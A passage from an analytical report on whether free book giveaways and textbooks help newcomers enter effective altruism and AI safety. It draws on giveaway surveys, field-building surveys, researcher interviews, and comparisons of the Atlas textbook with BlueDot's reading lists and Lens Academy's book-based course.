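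The organisers tried to make it clear that they expected recipients to read the book and answer a survey, because they didn't want people to take a copy and leave it unread. They sent the survey, which was anonymous, about two months after giving out each book. Of the 74 people who described what they had known beforehand, 28 hadn't known what effective altruism was, and 14 had already read several articles or a book about it.

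A second group of organisers advertised the book in short videos on TikTok, and 359 people ordered it. About 320 of the orders came from a single video, in which Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, danced. Ordering was free and only required filling in a form, so some people may have been more interested in Bankman-Fried than in the book. The organisers later emailed a two-question survey and paid $10 to everyone who answered, whether or not they had read anything. They didn't report how long they waited before sending it.

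The smallest giveaway began in December 2018, when a member of the effective altruism movement offered the book to friends on Facebook and followers on Instagram. About 28 people got a copy, including six who heard through the giver's brother or a friend. The giver planned to wait four months before sending a survey, because they had noticed that it often takes a while to start a new book. The published account predates the survey, so it has no figures on reading or changes in behaviour.

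### What the respondents had read

Of the 78 people in New Zealand who answered the question about reading, 42 (54%) had finished the book, 23 (29%) had read part of it and 13 (17%) had read none. Of the 58 TikTok recipients who replied, 35 (60%) had read at least some of the book, compared with 83% in New Zealand.

The TikTok figure may still be more trustworthy, because that survey offered $10 even to people who had never opened the book. Their counterparts in New Zealand had little reason to fill in an unpaid questionnaire and perhaps felt a bit guilty. The payment didn't produce an unusually high response rate, though. A fault in the order form prevented about half the TikTok recipients from agreeing to a survey, so the organisers could invite only 192 people. Of those, 58 (30%) replied, almost the same as the 32% who sent valid answers in New Zealand.

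### What the missing answers could hide

These percentages describe only the people who replied. If *r* is the response rate and *f* is the share of respondents who read the part in question, then the share of all recipients who read it lies between *rf* and *rf* + (1 − *r*), as with the invented paperback.

In the New Zealand giveaway of 250 books, 78 recipients answered the question about reading, so *r* is 31.2%. Of those, 53.8% had finished the book (*f*), so the lower limit on the share of all recipients who finished it is 0.312 × 0.538, or 16.8%. The upper limit, which assumes that everyone who didn't answer also finished it, is 16.8% + 68.8%, or 85.6%.

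| Giveaway | Copies | Answered the reading question | Respondents who read at least part | Possible share of all recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, first 250 copies | 250 | 78 (31%) | 83% | 26% to 95% |
| New Zealand, to the end of 2019 | 1,244 | About 294 (24%) | 84% | 20% to 96% |
| TikTok | 359 | 58 (16%) | 60% | 10% to 94% |
| Facebook and Instagram friends | About 28 | Survey not yet sent | No figure | 0% to 100% |

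The New Zealand group kept sending out books, and by the end of 2019 it had sent almost five times as many. The range widened from 69 to 76 percentage points because a smaller share of people answered the survey. The later figures probably include most of the earlier respondents, so the similar result of 84% doesn't independently confirm the earlier one.

The TikTok range depends on how one treats the people whom the organisers never invited. If the fault in the form affected people at random, those left out are unlikely to differ much from the others, and it is reasonable to calculate the range from the 192 invitations alone, which gives 18% to 88%. However, some of them may have opted out of being invited, and those people were perhaps less interested in the book.

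Neither end of these ranges is likely. If the New Zealand recipients who didn't answer were half as likely to have finished the book as those who answered, another 46 people would have finished it, making 88 in total, or 35% of the 250 recipients. If they were a quarter as likely, the figure would be 26%. Under the first assumption, 35% of the TikTok recipients would have read at least some of the book. The factor of a half is a guess, and the surveys can't show whether it is right.

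Supporters of effective altruism have made their own guesses about how many people read books they are given. In one online discussion, a participant guessed that someone had a less than 10% chance of finishing a free book, while another thought that about 20% would spend ten hours on one. *The unreasonable effectiveness of gifting the 80000 Hours book* assumes that about half of friends who are given a book will read it, and calls this conservative. In New Zealand, at least 17% finished if the respondents answered honestly, so the lowest guess was too low there. The 50% guess is within the possible range, but it is about gifts between friends, and the only giveaway of that kind in the table has no results yet.

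All of these limits depend on honest answers. The New Zealand survey was anonymous, which should have made it easier to admit to not reading, but it also meant the organisers couldn't send reminders to people who hadn't replied. Whittington and colleagues wrote that they would arrange for reminders if they repeated the exercise.

Many people used the survey to say that they hadn't read the book yet, so one of the organisers later considered telling such people not to fill it in and reminding them later. This is a reasonable way to get people to read, but it would have made the data worse. If the 13 non-readers among the first 78 respondents had not responded, all the remaining respondents would have read some of the book, and the possible range would have grown from 26–95% to 26–100%.

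Several of the New Zealand respondents had not started reading after two months, and some of them probably started later. A later survey would count these slower readers, but by then people might have forgotten how far they got or stopped using the email address they gave.

The number of copies also differs from the number of readers because people pass books on. The first New Zealand respondents had lent theirs to an average of 0.92 other people. The survey didn't reach the borrowers, some of whom may have read copies that the original recipients hadn't.

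### What people did afterwards

In New Zealand, 65 survey respondents had read at least part of the book. Of these, 16 (25%) said it had made them reconsider their career, which is a much smaller step than changing one, and 20 (31%) were reconsidering what they ate. The 16 people make up 6% of the 250 recipients, which is the lowest possible figure for the whole group.

Of 73 respondents, 13 said they had considered themselves effective altruists before receiving the book, and 31 of 62 said they did afterwards. People gave both answers in the same survey, so the "before" figure relies on their memory of what they had thought months earlier. There is some reason to doubt those memories, because eight people in the larger set of New Zealand responses said that they had already been effective altruists before receiving the book and also that they hadn't known what effective altruism was.

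The New Zealand group also handles donations to charities it recommends, so people's plans can be compared with their donations. Survey respondents expected to increase their giving to effective charities by a total equal to NZ$56 a year for every book sent out. In the first year after receiving a book, new donors gave the group's charitable trust about NZ$28 per book. Some people may have donated elsewhere, and some of the new donors might have given without the book. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat stated plans as results.

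The TikTok respondents reported smaller changes. Four of the 58 had become more involved in effective altruism and six had changed or increased their donations, while 34 reported no effect. One person had become more sceptical about people who try to do good. None of the answers suggested that the book had greatly changed anyone's life.

The organisers estimated that between 4 and 25 of all the recipients had become more involved. They got the lower number by assuming that no non-respondents had, and the higher one by assuming that non-respondents were just like respondents, which they called dubious. The range doesn't cover the possibility that non-respondents were more affected than respondents, but this seems unlikely.

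They also compared the names and email addresses of people who had ordered books with the records of other effective altruism programmes, a check that doesn't depend on anyone answering a survey. They found three matches. One of the three had applied to an introductory course two months before ordering the book, so the book can't have prompted that application. Someone who gives away AI safety books could make the same comparison with applications to BlueDot's courses, if the recipients agreed.

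Even perfect records wouldn't show what the recipients would have done without a book. A commenter on the New Zealand results suggested using a waiting list. Half of the people who asked for a book, chosen at random, would receive it three months after the others, and everyone would answer the same survey just before the second batch went out. If similar people answered in each half, any difference between the halves, apart from chance, would be due to the book. None of the three giveaways had such a comparison group.

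The giver who used Facebook planned a simpler approach, asking people only about things they had already done and wouldn't have done without the book. This avoids counting promises. But it is hard for people to know what they would have done without a particular book, and those who like the giver may overestimate its effect.

### Giveaways closer to AI safety

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, runs the largest giveaway with reading data, offering a free book to people who join its newsletter. It says it spent $1.04 million on this in 2022 and sent out about 46,000 books, or roughly $23 a copy. People could choose *Doing Good Better*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which is only partly about AI, or the organisation's own careers guide.

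Bella (2023), in *80,000 Hours has been putting much more resources into growing our audience*, reported that 89% of the recipients surveyed had read at least some of their book and 38% had read all of it. Bella, who led the organisation's marketing, had not finished analysing the survey and warned readers to adjust the figures down for selective replies and exaggeration. She didn't give the response rate, which is needed to calculate the possible range for all recipients. The share who finished their book could be between 4% and 94% if 10% of recipients answered, or between 11% and 81% if 30% did.

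The results also combine answers about three books. The careers guide accounted for over half of the orders, so most answers may be about a book of practical advice on choosing a job. People might treat *The Precipice* quite differently.

A separate, second-hand figure for *The Precipice* comes from a participant in an online discussion, who recalled an earlier experiment in which 80,000 Hours mailed people the book and asked about it a month later. By then 15% said they had read all of it, and about 7% said they had read at least half. The second group presumably excludes those who finished, in which case about 22% had read at least half. This is much lower than Bella's 38% for finishing, but a month is a short time to receive and read a long book, and it isn't clear how many people answered.

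Bella preferred printed books to ebooks partly because she expected people to be more excited by something that arrives in the post. She also recalled older, smaller data in which most people who received a code for a free ebook never redeemed it, but she couldn't find the source. If she is right, reading rates from these giveaways are probably higher than the rate for a free online textbook such as the Atlas, because people can bookmark it and forget about it.

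80,000 Hours still offers free copies of *The Precipice*, now along with three other titles, and a partner called Impact Books sends them out. The organisation tries not to fill orders that seem to come from websites that list free things. This probably raises the reading rate a little, though the offer page doesn't give one. The summary in *80 000 hours review 2023 to mid 2025* (2025) reports no results from the book survey, though it mentions an internal analysis that led the organisation to spend less on paid advertisements and YouTube sponsorships.

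Impact Books has also distributed *Uncontrollable*, Darren McKee's introduction for general readers to the dangers of superintelligence. A supporter offered to buy copies for anyone who asked, then arranged for Impact Books to take the orders. The supporter wanted as many people as possible to read it, especially people new to the subject, and encouraged recipients to pass it on. The announcement includes neither the number of copies sent nor any data on whether people read them, so it shows only that free copies were available.

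Effective Altruism London also gave away books at events, including *Superintelligence*, and thought the gifts made people more engaged, but it didn't compare recipients with people who weren't offered a book. A student group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave away nearly all of its 50 or so books at a fair for new members. It tried to match each book to the student's subject, with *Superintelligence* for computer scientists. New members said they were grateful, and the organisers judged the event a success by the interest it created in the group, but they didn't report how many students read their books.

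Gifts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are harder to track. When MIRI asked its supporters to buy copies as Christmas presents, it had no way of knowing who would receive them, so it couldn't survey the recipients. A student group could get a more precise answer from a much smaller giveaway. If it recorded the names of 50 people who took the book and 45 of them replied to a survey, the possible range for the share who read it would be only ten percentage points wide, though the result would apply to those 50 students and not to newcomers in general.

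## What researchers and programme alumni say they read first

The giveaway surveys asked people what they did after receiving a book. Other surveys ask people who already work on AI safety or related problems how they got there. Some of these ask what people came across first, and others ask what influenced them most. Few respondents first came across the subject through a book, but quite a lot say a book influenced them later.

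### The effective altruism surveys

The largest samples come from the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs among people in the effective altruism movement. Respondents say where they first heard of effective altruism, not AI safety, so their answers are indirect evidence about newcomers to AI safety. In *EA Survey 2022*, 13.1% chose "a book, article, or blog post", behind personal contacts (22.6%) and 80,000 Hours (13.5%).

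In the 2024 round the share was almost the same, at 12.7%. Of the 220 respondents who gave details of the text, 111 mentioned a book. If books were equally common among the others who chose that answer, about 6% of all respondents first heard of effective altruism from a book.

Respondents most often named *Doing Good Better*, with 33 mentions, and *The Life You Can Save*, by the philosopher Peter Singer, with 23. Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* had five, though other people mentioned it after choosing LessWrong as their answer. The analysts' list of titles leaves out 30 book mentions. Even if all 30 were of books on AI, fewer than 2% of respondents would have started with one.

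On a separate question about what had been important for getting involved, 36% of highly engaged respondents and 18% of less engaged ones ticked a book, compared with the 6% who started with one. Part of the gap is because people could tick as many factors as they liked, and they chose 3.7 on average. But it also suggests that many people read a book after something else had introduced them to the movement.

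The one comparison for people who care most about AI comes from an earlier round of the survey, in which 26% of those who supported work on AI and the long-term future had first heard of effective altruism through the forum LessWrong, compared with 12% of the whole sample. The analyst who reported this saw little other difference, except that the other sources had correspondingly lower shares. Nothing suggests that AI supporters were more likely than other members to have come from a book. The same analyst considered asking in a later round whether people had read particular titles, which would have come closer to measuring how many people read the books.

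### What a funder asked people in the field

Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has twice surveyed people who work on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In 2023 it asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of the team that ran the survey, gives results for 329 people. These are the main written influences they named, with some others for comparison.

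| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals, online course | 5 | 2% |

Yudkowsky's 37 mentions are probably for work published online, such as the Harry Potter story and the Sequences, a long series of essays on LessWrong. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was not published until two years later.

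The entries for Bostrom and Ord come closest to a count of books about AI risk. If nobody named both, they account for 24 people, or 7% of the sample. The share for books is probably a little lower, because Bostrom has also written influential papers. Russell and Christian are not on the published list, where the lowest count is five mentions, so *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem* probably had fewer than five each.

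Respondents mentioned the AI Safety Fundamentals course less than half as often as Bostrom. This is weak evidence about courses in general, since the survey mostly covered influences from 2020 to 2022, when the course was new. Some people who followed its reading list in a student group may also have credited the group rather than the course.

Coefficient Giving has an interest in the result because it funds many of the programmes that people named. It found some respondents through those programmes, and everyone knew who was asking. This probably favours programmes over books. The limit of four also hides moderate influences, so a book that helped a hundred respondents a little might not appear at all, particularly as some people used a place for "my partner" or "inherent curiosity".

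The 2020 survey was smaller but covered both the first encounter and the strongest influences. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes an invitation-only survey of people whose careers Open Philanthropy and its advisers considered especially promising. It had 217 respondents. Open Philanthropy had planned for the questionnaire to take two hours, but Rose guessed that the typical respondent needed about three.

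One question was "Tell us about how you first learned about EA/EA-adjacent ideas." The adjacent ideas were mostly Bostrom's work on existential risk and the thinking about rationality associated with LessWrong. Rose sorted the answers by source. According to Open Philanthropy, school and university classes came up in about 4% of cases, and Rose was surprised to find them ahead of Bostrom's work. So fewer than about nine of the 217 people first learned of these ideas through Bostrom's writing.

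Rose found only seven influences that were strong on several measures, including Bostrom's works, 80,000 Hours, and the writings of Yudkowsky and Singer. Most people who credited Bostrom must therefore have met related ideas elsewhere first.

Some respondents may have met Bostrom's ideas through a blog. Several named Wait But Why, which publishes long illustrated articles and whose post on superintelligence drew on Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. A survey that asks people for their source will record the blog, although the post's argument came partly from a book.

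The sorting also reduced the share of first encounters attributed to friends. If a friend mentioned the Harry Potter story in passing and the respondent then read all of it, Rose counted the story as the source. Personal contacts played some part in 36% of first encounters, but Rose counted them as the source in about 26%. Someone who says "I found it in a book" may have needed a friend to recommend the book.

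Open Philanthropy found that respondents gave written works 20% to 30% of the credit for overall influence when considering a list of 34 organisations, works and discussion groups. The share was about 15% on a question where they could also name individuals they had talked to. Written works include articles and blogs, so the share for books must be smaller.

Respondents were not very consistent. Of the 50 Rose checked in detail, about 20% named one organisation, work or discussion group among their top influences early in the survey, then preferred a different one when they saw the list. Rose suspected that people looking at a list sometimes answer the easier question of whether they like each item. That would favour a famous book. The typical respondent was also looking back about five years, as the median year of first contact was 2015.

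These newcomers were also unusually well educated. In Rose's *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021), 39% had a doctorate or were working on one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. Many were in fields other than AI. People with this much education may be more willing than others to read a dense book by a philosopher. Rose also calls the data mostly a record of success stories, so survivorship bias applies here too.

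### Surveys with no usable answer about books

Several surveys of AI safety researchers and students could have shown more about what newcomers read. AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes questions on background, personality, moral values and opinions about the field, but none on what people had read. About 60% of the researchers had been involved for less than two years, so a question about reading would have produced around 75 fairly recent recollections.

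*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* brings together two more surveys. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, asked respondents in early 2021 what information they lacked and what would help them. Academics wanted reading lists and overviews more than people in industry did. The analysis doesn't report what either group had already read. One of the people behind the survey estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of Robert Miles, the YouTube educator, so the sample would have been a poor one for comparing books with videos anyway.

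The other survey covered 61 people connected with the AI Safety Fundamentals course. Many mentioned more "reading and understanding" when asked about their next steps, alongside jobs, internships and further degrees. It's unclear from the published summary whether they meant books or papers.

The most relevant survey may be one from Apart Research, which organises short research events. In a comment on the analysis, Apart offered to share private results from a survey that asked 70 people, in effect, "what converted you". The results don't seem to be public. This was probably the survey launched in *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety*, whose organisers expected about 100 responses and planned to compare people's first exposure with the arguments they now found convincing.

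Its first version had problems that any such survey will have. One reader gave up on it partly because they had learned about AI safety gradually and had no idea when they first heard of it. The organisers had also asked for a single total of the books, articles, blogs, forum posts, documentaries, films and podcasts a person had consumed. Another reader pointed out that only forum posts could take anyone past 200, so the question mainly measured how much time people spent on forums. The organisers then changed the question to ask which learning tasks people had completed.

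The EA Survey also puts books and blog posts in one answer, and Open Philanthropy put them in one category. This is sensible for comparing writing with events or conversations, but someone deciding whether to write a textbook or a series of posts needs separate figures for each.

### Eleven researchers interviewed at Nonlinear

Interviews can show the order in which people read things better than tick-box surveys, which don't record it. An interviewer for a project at Nonlinear, an organisation linked to effective altruism, asked eleven people how they had entered AI safety. Three said *Superintelligence* was particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same of writing by 80,000 Hours. At least one person, Scott Emmons, named both, so at most five of the eleven named either one.

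The table gives the earliest influence in each profile and the text, person or event that seems to have moved its subject further towards safety work.

| Researcher | Earliest influence mentioned | Later influence |
|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | Knew of AI safety at college, no text named | *Embedded Agency*, a forum sequence |
| Alex Turner | *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | *Superintelligence* |
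| Vael Gates | Interest in computer models of thought | Contact with CHAI |
| Justin Shovelain | Posts on a mailing list, about 2003 | A fellowship at what is now MIRI |
| William Saunders | Early writing on rationality and effective altruism | A MIRI summer programme and an internship |
| Ondrej Bajgar | The Wait But Why article on AI | AI conferences attended while working at IBM |
| Dan Hendrycks | *The Limits of Morality*, by Shelly Kagan | Advice to go into AI |
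| Ethan Perez | 80,000 Hours | *AI Safety via Debate*, a research paper |
| Stephen Casper | Effective altruism, at high school | *Superintelligence* |
| Scott Emmons | *Practical Ethics*, by Peter Singer | *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours |
| Ramana Kumar | LessWrong and the Sequences | A MIRI workshop |

No one names a book on AI safety as their earliest influence. In all three cases where *Superintelligence* mattered, the reader already had some connection to related ideas. Casper belonged to an effective altruism club and was heading for biology, and the book prompted a move to statistics and machine learning. Emmons had become interested in utilitarianism through a first-year university ethics course. *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours then turned Emmons's general wish to do research into an interest in AI safety.

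Hendrycks later wrote a 600-page textbook for newcomers, but came to the field through moral philosophy and a recommendation from someone who knew about AI. Bajgar read a blog post, became convinced that AI would be very important, and started studying machine learning, though not safety. Bajgar began to worry about safety later, at conferences, on seeing how fast the field was moving and how few people seemed to be thinking about the long-term effects.

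The important texts for Wentworth and Perez were written for people with technical knowledge and would not have been much use to someone in their first month. Wentworth had spent years thinking about the nature of agency when *Embedded Agency*, which resembled that work, appeared in 2018. Perez was already doing a doctorate when the debate paper drew them towards safety.

The interviewer warned that the eleven were not a random sample and that survivorship bias could affect the results. All of them knew about effective altruism or the rationality community, and most were active in at least one. People who came to AI safety through computer security or public policy might have read different things.

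The researchers agree on *Superintelligence* partly because they had few alternatives. The interviewer said it was one of the main books on AI risk when they became interested, and suggested *Human Compatible* or *The Alignment Problem* for people starting now. Neither had been published when Turner read Bostrom's book in 2017.

When the same researchers gave advice, many recommended reading papers, at least one a day if possible. They mentioned books as a way to learn the mathematics and machine learning that the work requires. Turner, for example, studied a lot of mathematics from a guide published by MIRI. Established researchers may therefore read many textbooks but none on AI safety.

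### When the important book comes late, or early

Turner's case is the clearest because Turner wrote about it at the time. In a post as TurnTrout during the second year of a doctorate, Turner described finding the Harry Potter story a year earlier, then reading the Sequences, and then reading more about alignment. Turner already accepted by then that alignment was a serious problem, but it seemed to be "basically The Problem" only after Turner finished *Superintelligence*.

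The interview at Nonlinear goes straight from the fan fiction to Bostrom, omitting the Sequences. This makes the path look shorter than it was, though it isn't wrong. Recollections from ten years ago probably omit several steps, given that a summary of such a well-documented case omits one.

Turner doubted that others could be expected to follow the same route, since it had taken so long. Turner had also accepted much of the case in *Superintelligence* before reading it. Someone who hadn't might have reacted very differently, which is a reason to be careful about giving the book to newcomers based on such stories.

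Other people came across a book early, but something else was decisive. A member of Coefficient Giving's team, who wrote *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, also collected nine stories from people who had started relevant work within roughly the past five years. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, was handed *Superintelligence* in the first week of university in 2015. When asked what had mattered most, Hobbhahn cited people who already took AI safety seriously, personal grants and the MATS fellowship, but not the book.

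Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, got a copy of *The Precipice* when starting at Harvard, then joined a small group that met in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. Wu mostly credited the students who noticed them and kept encouraging them to apply for things. In both cases, someone was given a book and later entered the field. Neither story shows that the book was necessary, though a giveaway organiser could reasonably count both as successes.

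Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, read the Harry Potter story and LessWrong at school but didn't expect advanced AI to arrive soon. During a physics doctorate, Kidd worked on climate change and then nuclear winter, and turned to AI risk after reading *The Precipice*. Kidd then took the AI Safety Fundamentals course and joined an early round of MATS, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

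A survey could find that 11% or 56% of these nine people "read a book", depending on which books it counts. Only Hobbhahn's account includes a book mainly about AI. Counting *The Precipice* adds Wu and Kidd, and counting *Doing Good Better* brings the total to four. The Harry Potter story would add a fifth person, Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who found LessWrong and effective altruism through it at 14.

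The writer chose the nine people to illustrate a case for funding programmes and says the selection is somewhat cherry-picked. Eight of the published stories are lightly edited summaries by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so a book that someone mentioned briefly could have been left out. The remarks on what mattered most are better evidence because they are in people's own words.

### Three answers on Slack

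The result most favourable to books seems to come from a smaller inquiry. A data scientist who was trying to form a view on AI safety used the AI Safety Fundamentals course's Slack workspace to find people who had worked in machine learning before they became interested in safety. Three people replied. They had first heard of the subject from 80,000 Hours or LessWrong, but all said that *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them.

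One more person replied, but the data scientist excluded the reply, explaining that this person had become interested in AI safety before machine learning. After the results appeared, the person wrote that they had read *Superintelligence* some years earlier and thought well of it, but had not mentioned it in their reply. A fifth person never answered.

The exclusion followed a rule unrelated to the book, but it changes the impression the result gives. With the excluded person counted, three out of four named *Superintelligence* as an influence, rather than three out of three. Among everyone the data scientist contacted, the figure is at least three out of five. All four had probably read the book and liked it.

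The data scientist offered to count the fourth person as another case unless that person thought the book hadn't really influenced them. This was generous, since the person had only said they liked the book. With such a small sample, a choice like this can move the result by 25 percentage points.

The inquiry adds to the larger surveys by describing three people whom a philosopher's book persuaded to take an interest in safety, even though they already knew machine learning and the book had little technical detail. Perhaps they needed an argument for why the problem mattered more than they needed an explanation of the technology. But the inquiry reached only people who later joined a course on the subject.

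*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that Gates, one of the people interviewed at Nonlinear, talked to nearly 100 AI researchers about safety, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment. *Superintelligence* had been out for years by then, which suggests that many specialists had not come across any book on the subject.

### People who entered more recently

These recollections are all old for such a fast-changing field. Rose thought that most of the influences in the 2020 survey dated from 2015 to 2018, and most of those in the 2023 survey from 2020 to 2022. Both surveys predate Hendrycks's textbook and the Atlas, so the absence of textbooks from the answers isn't evidence that newcomers ignore them now.

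Before 2023, many people came to AI safety through effective altruism, so they often read Singer or MacAskill before Bostrom. The writer from Coefficient Giving thinks it is now more common to encounter AI safety directly. If so, a book such as *Doing Good Better* should matter less to newcomers than it did to the people in these surveys. An introductory book on AI safety could matter more, unless newcomers first learn about the subject from a video or a chatbot.

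The only figures that separate recent arrivals come from the 2024 EA Survey. Among the newest group, about 9% had first heard of effective altruism through a book, article or blog post, compared with 12.7% of all respondents. Almost 25% had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours, compared with 16% of all respondents. This fits the idea that books are becoming a less common starting point, but the survey grouped books with articles and blog posts, and it asked about effective altruism rather than AI safety.

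The closest thing to a contrast among the individual stories is between Hobbhahn, who received *Superintelligence* in 2015, and Adam Kaufman, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. No book appears in Kaufman's story. Kaufman joined the Harvard AI Safety Team's reading group, which used the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum, made close friends there and later went to MATS. Kaufman already believed that superintelligence would be frightening but had not expected it soon, and grew more worried while watching language models improve, whereas a newcomer in 2015 needed an author to make that possibility vivid.

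Two people are too few to show a difference between generations. Wu started at Harvard before its AI safety group formally existed and received a book, but then depended on many of the same people and programmes as Kaufman. None of the nine stories clearly belongs to someone who entered the field between 2024 and 2026.

Researchers will also find it harder to detect the influence of books in future surveys by counting mentions of each title. With more books to choose from, each title could get fewer mentions even if more newcomers were reading books. They would need to ask about books in general before asking about specific titles.

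The best time to ask people what they have read would be when they apply to a course. Applicants are still new to the subject, so they have less to forget, and the answers would include people who later drop out. If the application form listed books and blog posts separately, with a question about how much of each book the applicant had read, the answers would also test the impression of BlueDot's organisers that most participants have already read one or the other.

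## Direct comparisons of books with other formats

Asking applicants what they have already read would show which formats newcomers use, but not which format serves them better. Finding that out requires comparing how similar people respond to a book and to another format, and few people have tried. Books may compete with reading lists, so that newcomers and organisers choose one or the other. The two may complement each other, for example when a course assigns one book chapter among other readings. Or newcomers may enter the field through courses, videos and conversations without needing a book.

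### The preference for a textbook at ML4Good

The boldest claim for books is in the Atlas's own first funding application on Manifund, which reported that 90% of participants at the ML4Good bootcamps preferred a beta version of the textbook to BlueDot's materials. The application doesn't specify how many people answered, when they answered, what the question was, or how much of BlueDot's material the participants had read.

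The sample was probably small. According to the application, ML4Good and another group, AI Safety North, together had about 150 students the previous year, and the quotations from ML4Good participants come from 2023 camps in France and Germany. If 20 people answered, 18 of them preferred the draft. Treating them as a random sample of participants gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. With 100 answers, the interval would be about 82% to 95%. Even 20 answers would show a clear majority for the draft, provided the question was fair.

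The bigger worry is that Segerie, one of those asking, had taught at six ML4Good camps. Participants who have just spent ten days with a teacher may be reluctant to say they prefer another organisation's readings. The writers also chose which results to show donors.

According to the same application, students who could read either BlueDot's links or a single text that organised the information for them "overwhelmingly" picked the single text without prompting. Choices are usually better evidence than stated preferences, but the application again includes no count. The single text may also have looked like less work, and students who chose it could still have given up later.

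Some organisers switched too. Groups in Germany and Russia used the draft instead of BlueDot's curriculum, and the writers learned of this only when the groups got in touch to thank them. These are the clearest cases of a book displacing a reading list, because the organisers could have used either and apparently had no connection with the writers. But organisers who looked at the draft and stayed with BlueDot would have had no reason to contact the writers.

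### What BlueDot's participants liked about the links

BlueDot's participants seem to have been happy with a reading list. In March 2024, 63% of responses to an open question about what people had found most valuable praised the resources and exercises, unprompted. Group discussions came next, at 50%. One participant quoted by Jones said that so much material exists that "having these curated reading lists was extremely helpful".

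This is compatible with the result from ML4Good because the BlueDot participant was comparing the list with searching alone, while people at ML4Good were comparing BlueDot's materials with a textbook. Only the ML4Good figure directly compares a textbook with BlueDot's materials, and it is less well documented.

Reader ratings are less favourable to the book. If they are taken at face value, people liked a typical BlueDot core resource more than a typical Atlas chapter. BlueDot's core resources averaged 4.35 out of 5 in 2024, compared with 4.2 for the Atlas's newer chapters and 3.7 for its older ones in early 2025. BlueDot's two lowest-rated core resources, an article about the chipmaker Nvidia and an introduction to interpretability, averaged 3.7, the same as the older Atlas chapters.

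However, the two groups of readers differed, and so did the material they rated. An Atlas chapter averages nearly 70 pages, which gives readers more to object to than a short article does. BlueDot's average also includes videos, which were rated higher than text. These ratings can't show which format is better, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on the 90%.

Jones also found that very low ratings came in roughly equal numbers from people who thought the content was too easy and people who thought it was too hard, sometimes for the same item. So even a textbook with the consistent level that the UBC founders valued could be too easy for some readers and too hard for others.

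The Atlas had a related problem. Its writers found that the early chapters of their draft didn't make enough connections between concepts. A continuous text should be better than a list at showing how ideas fit together, and the writers' later application on Manifund says that connections between concepts helped students most. They planned to add links between chapters as they revised.

### Chapters that people read on their own

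In the first application, the writers hoped that BlueDot would adopt the Atlas as its course textbook. By the second, they praised BlueDot's curation and said they wanted to make existing programmes more effective, not replace them. They may partly have been being diplomatic, but they had also added things that help organisers use the book alongside other material.

By then the Atlas had discussion guides for most chapters, and readers could hover over a technical term for a definition from AISafety.info. Facilitators from 13 university groups had asked for such guides, according to the later application. A group could use one chapter and its guide for a single meeting and take its other readings from elsewhere. The writers also suggested that people could read the interpretability chapter before starting ARENA or an interpretability project at MATS, though neither programme had agreed to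 this.

Separate chapters of other books are easier to find in use. A 2023 reading list for a Princeton course on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority, makes the introduction and first two chapters of *The Precipice* core reading, apart from eight optional pages. Two later chapters are optional but highly recommended. For the same week, *New Princeton course on longtermism* also lists a blog post, a web article and an animated video as optional. BlueDot's podcast episode on rogue AIs also uses part of a book, Hendrycks's textbook.

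Both extracts are about why people should worry about a risk, not the technical work of reducing it. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but organisers plausibly choose such extracts because they can usually find a paper or post on a technical method, while a careful general argument often needs a chapter.

The same writers' ideas also reach reading lists through their other work. According to the later Atlas application, BlueDot's interpretability curriculum includes Segerie's writing, so participants can read a co-author of the Atlas without reading the Atlas itself. The Atlas in turn drew on forum posts, podcast transcripts and materials from other courses, including BlueDot's. If a participant says a course taught them an idea, it may be hard to tell whether they first encountered it through a book or a link.

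### Lens Academy's two kinds of course

Lens Academy, a non-profit that runs free online courses on the dangers of superintelligence, built its first course from articles and videos, with exercises, an AI tutor and weekly group discussions. Twenty students took part in a seven-week trial. Lens then built a six-week introductory course around the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with the same kind of tutoring and group discussions.

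According to Lens Academy's *If Everyone Reads It, Nobody Dies*, the organization chose a book because its staff found very few good resources that beginners could easily understand for most of what they wanted to teach. In many such cases, the best resource was a chapter of the book. BlueDot's staff had the same difficulty with some topics but wrote their own articles.

Lens has little evidence yet that the book works better. It cites a trial book club that one of its course creators considered a remarkable success, and several people who mentioned the book when applying for a guidance call with another organisation, AI Safety Quest. It doesn't say how many people were in the club or how many applicants had started somewhere else. Lens wants the public to support a halt to the development of superintelligence, so it may count readers who agree with the book as successes even if they didn't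 understand the arguments against it.

In *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant describes expecting a single book to be restrictive, but finding that a shared book improved the discussions because each week built on earlier chapters. But participants on this course did much more than read. After each reading, they wrote down everything they could remember, then noted what confused them or what they doubted, before answering questions about it. Each person also had a partner who checked every week that they had done the reading.

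Any of these might explain the good experience. Another participant, commenting on the launch announcement, called the book just the "table stakes" and gave most of the credit to the course's structure and tutor. The same exercises would work with a list of articles, and Lens's founder says its other courses still consist of dozens of separate resources. The founder also expects to add other material to the book course, including an overview of the field and possible next steps, so it may end up somewhere between a single book and a list of resources.

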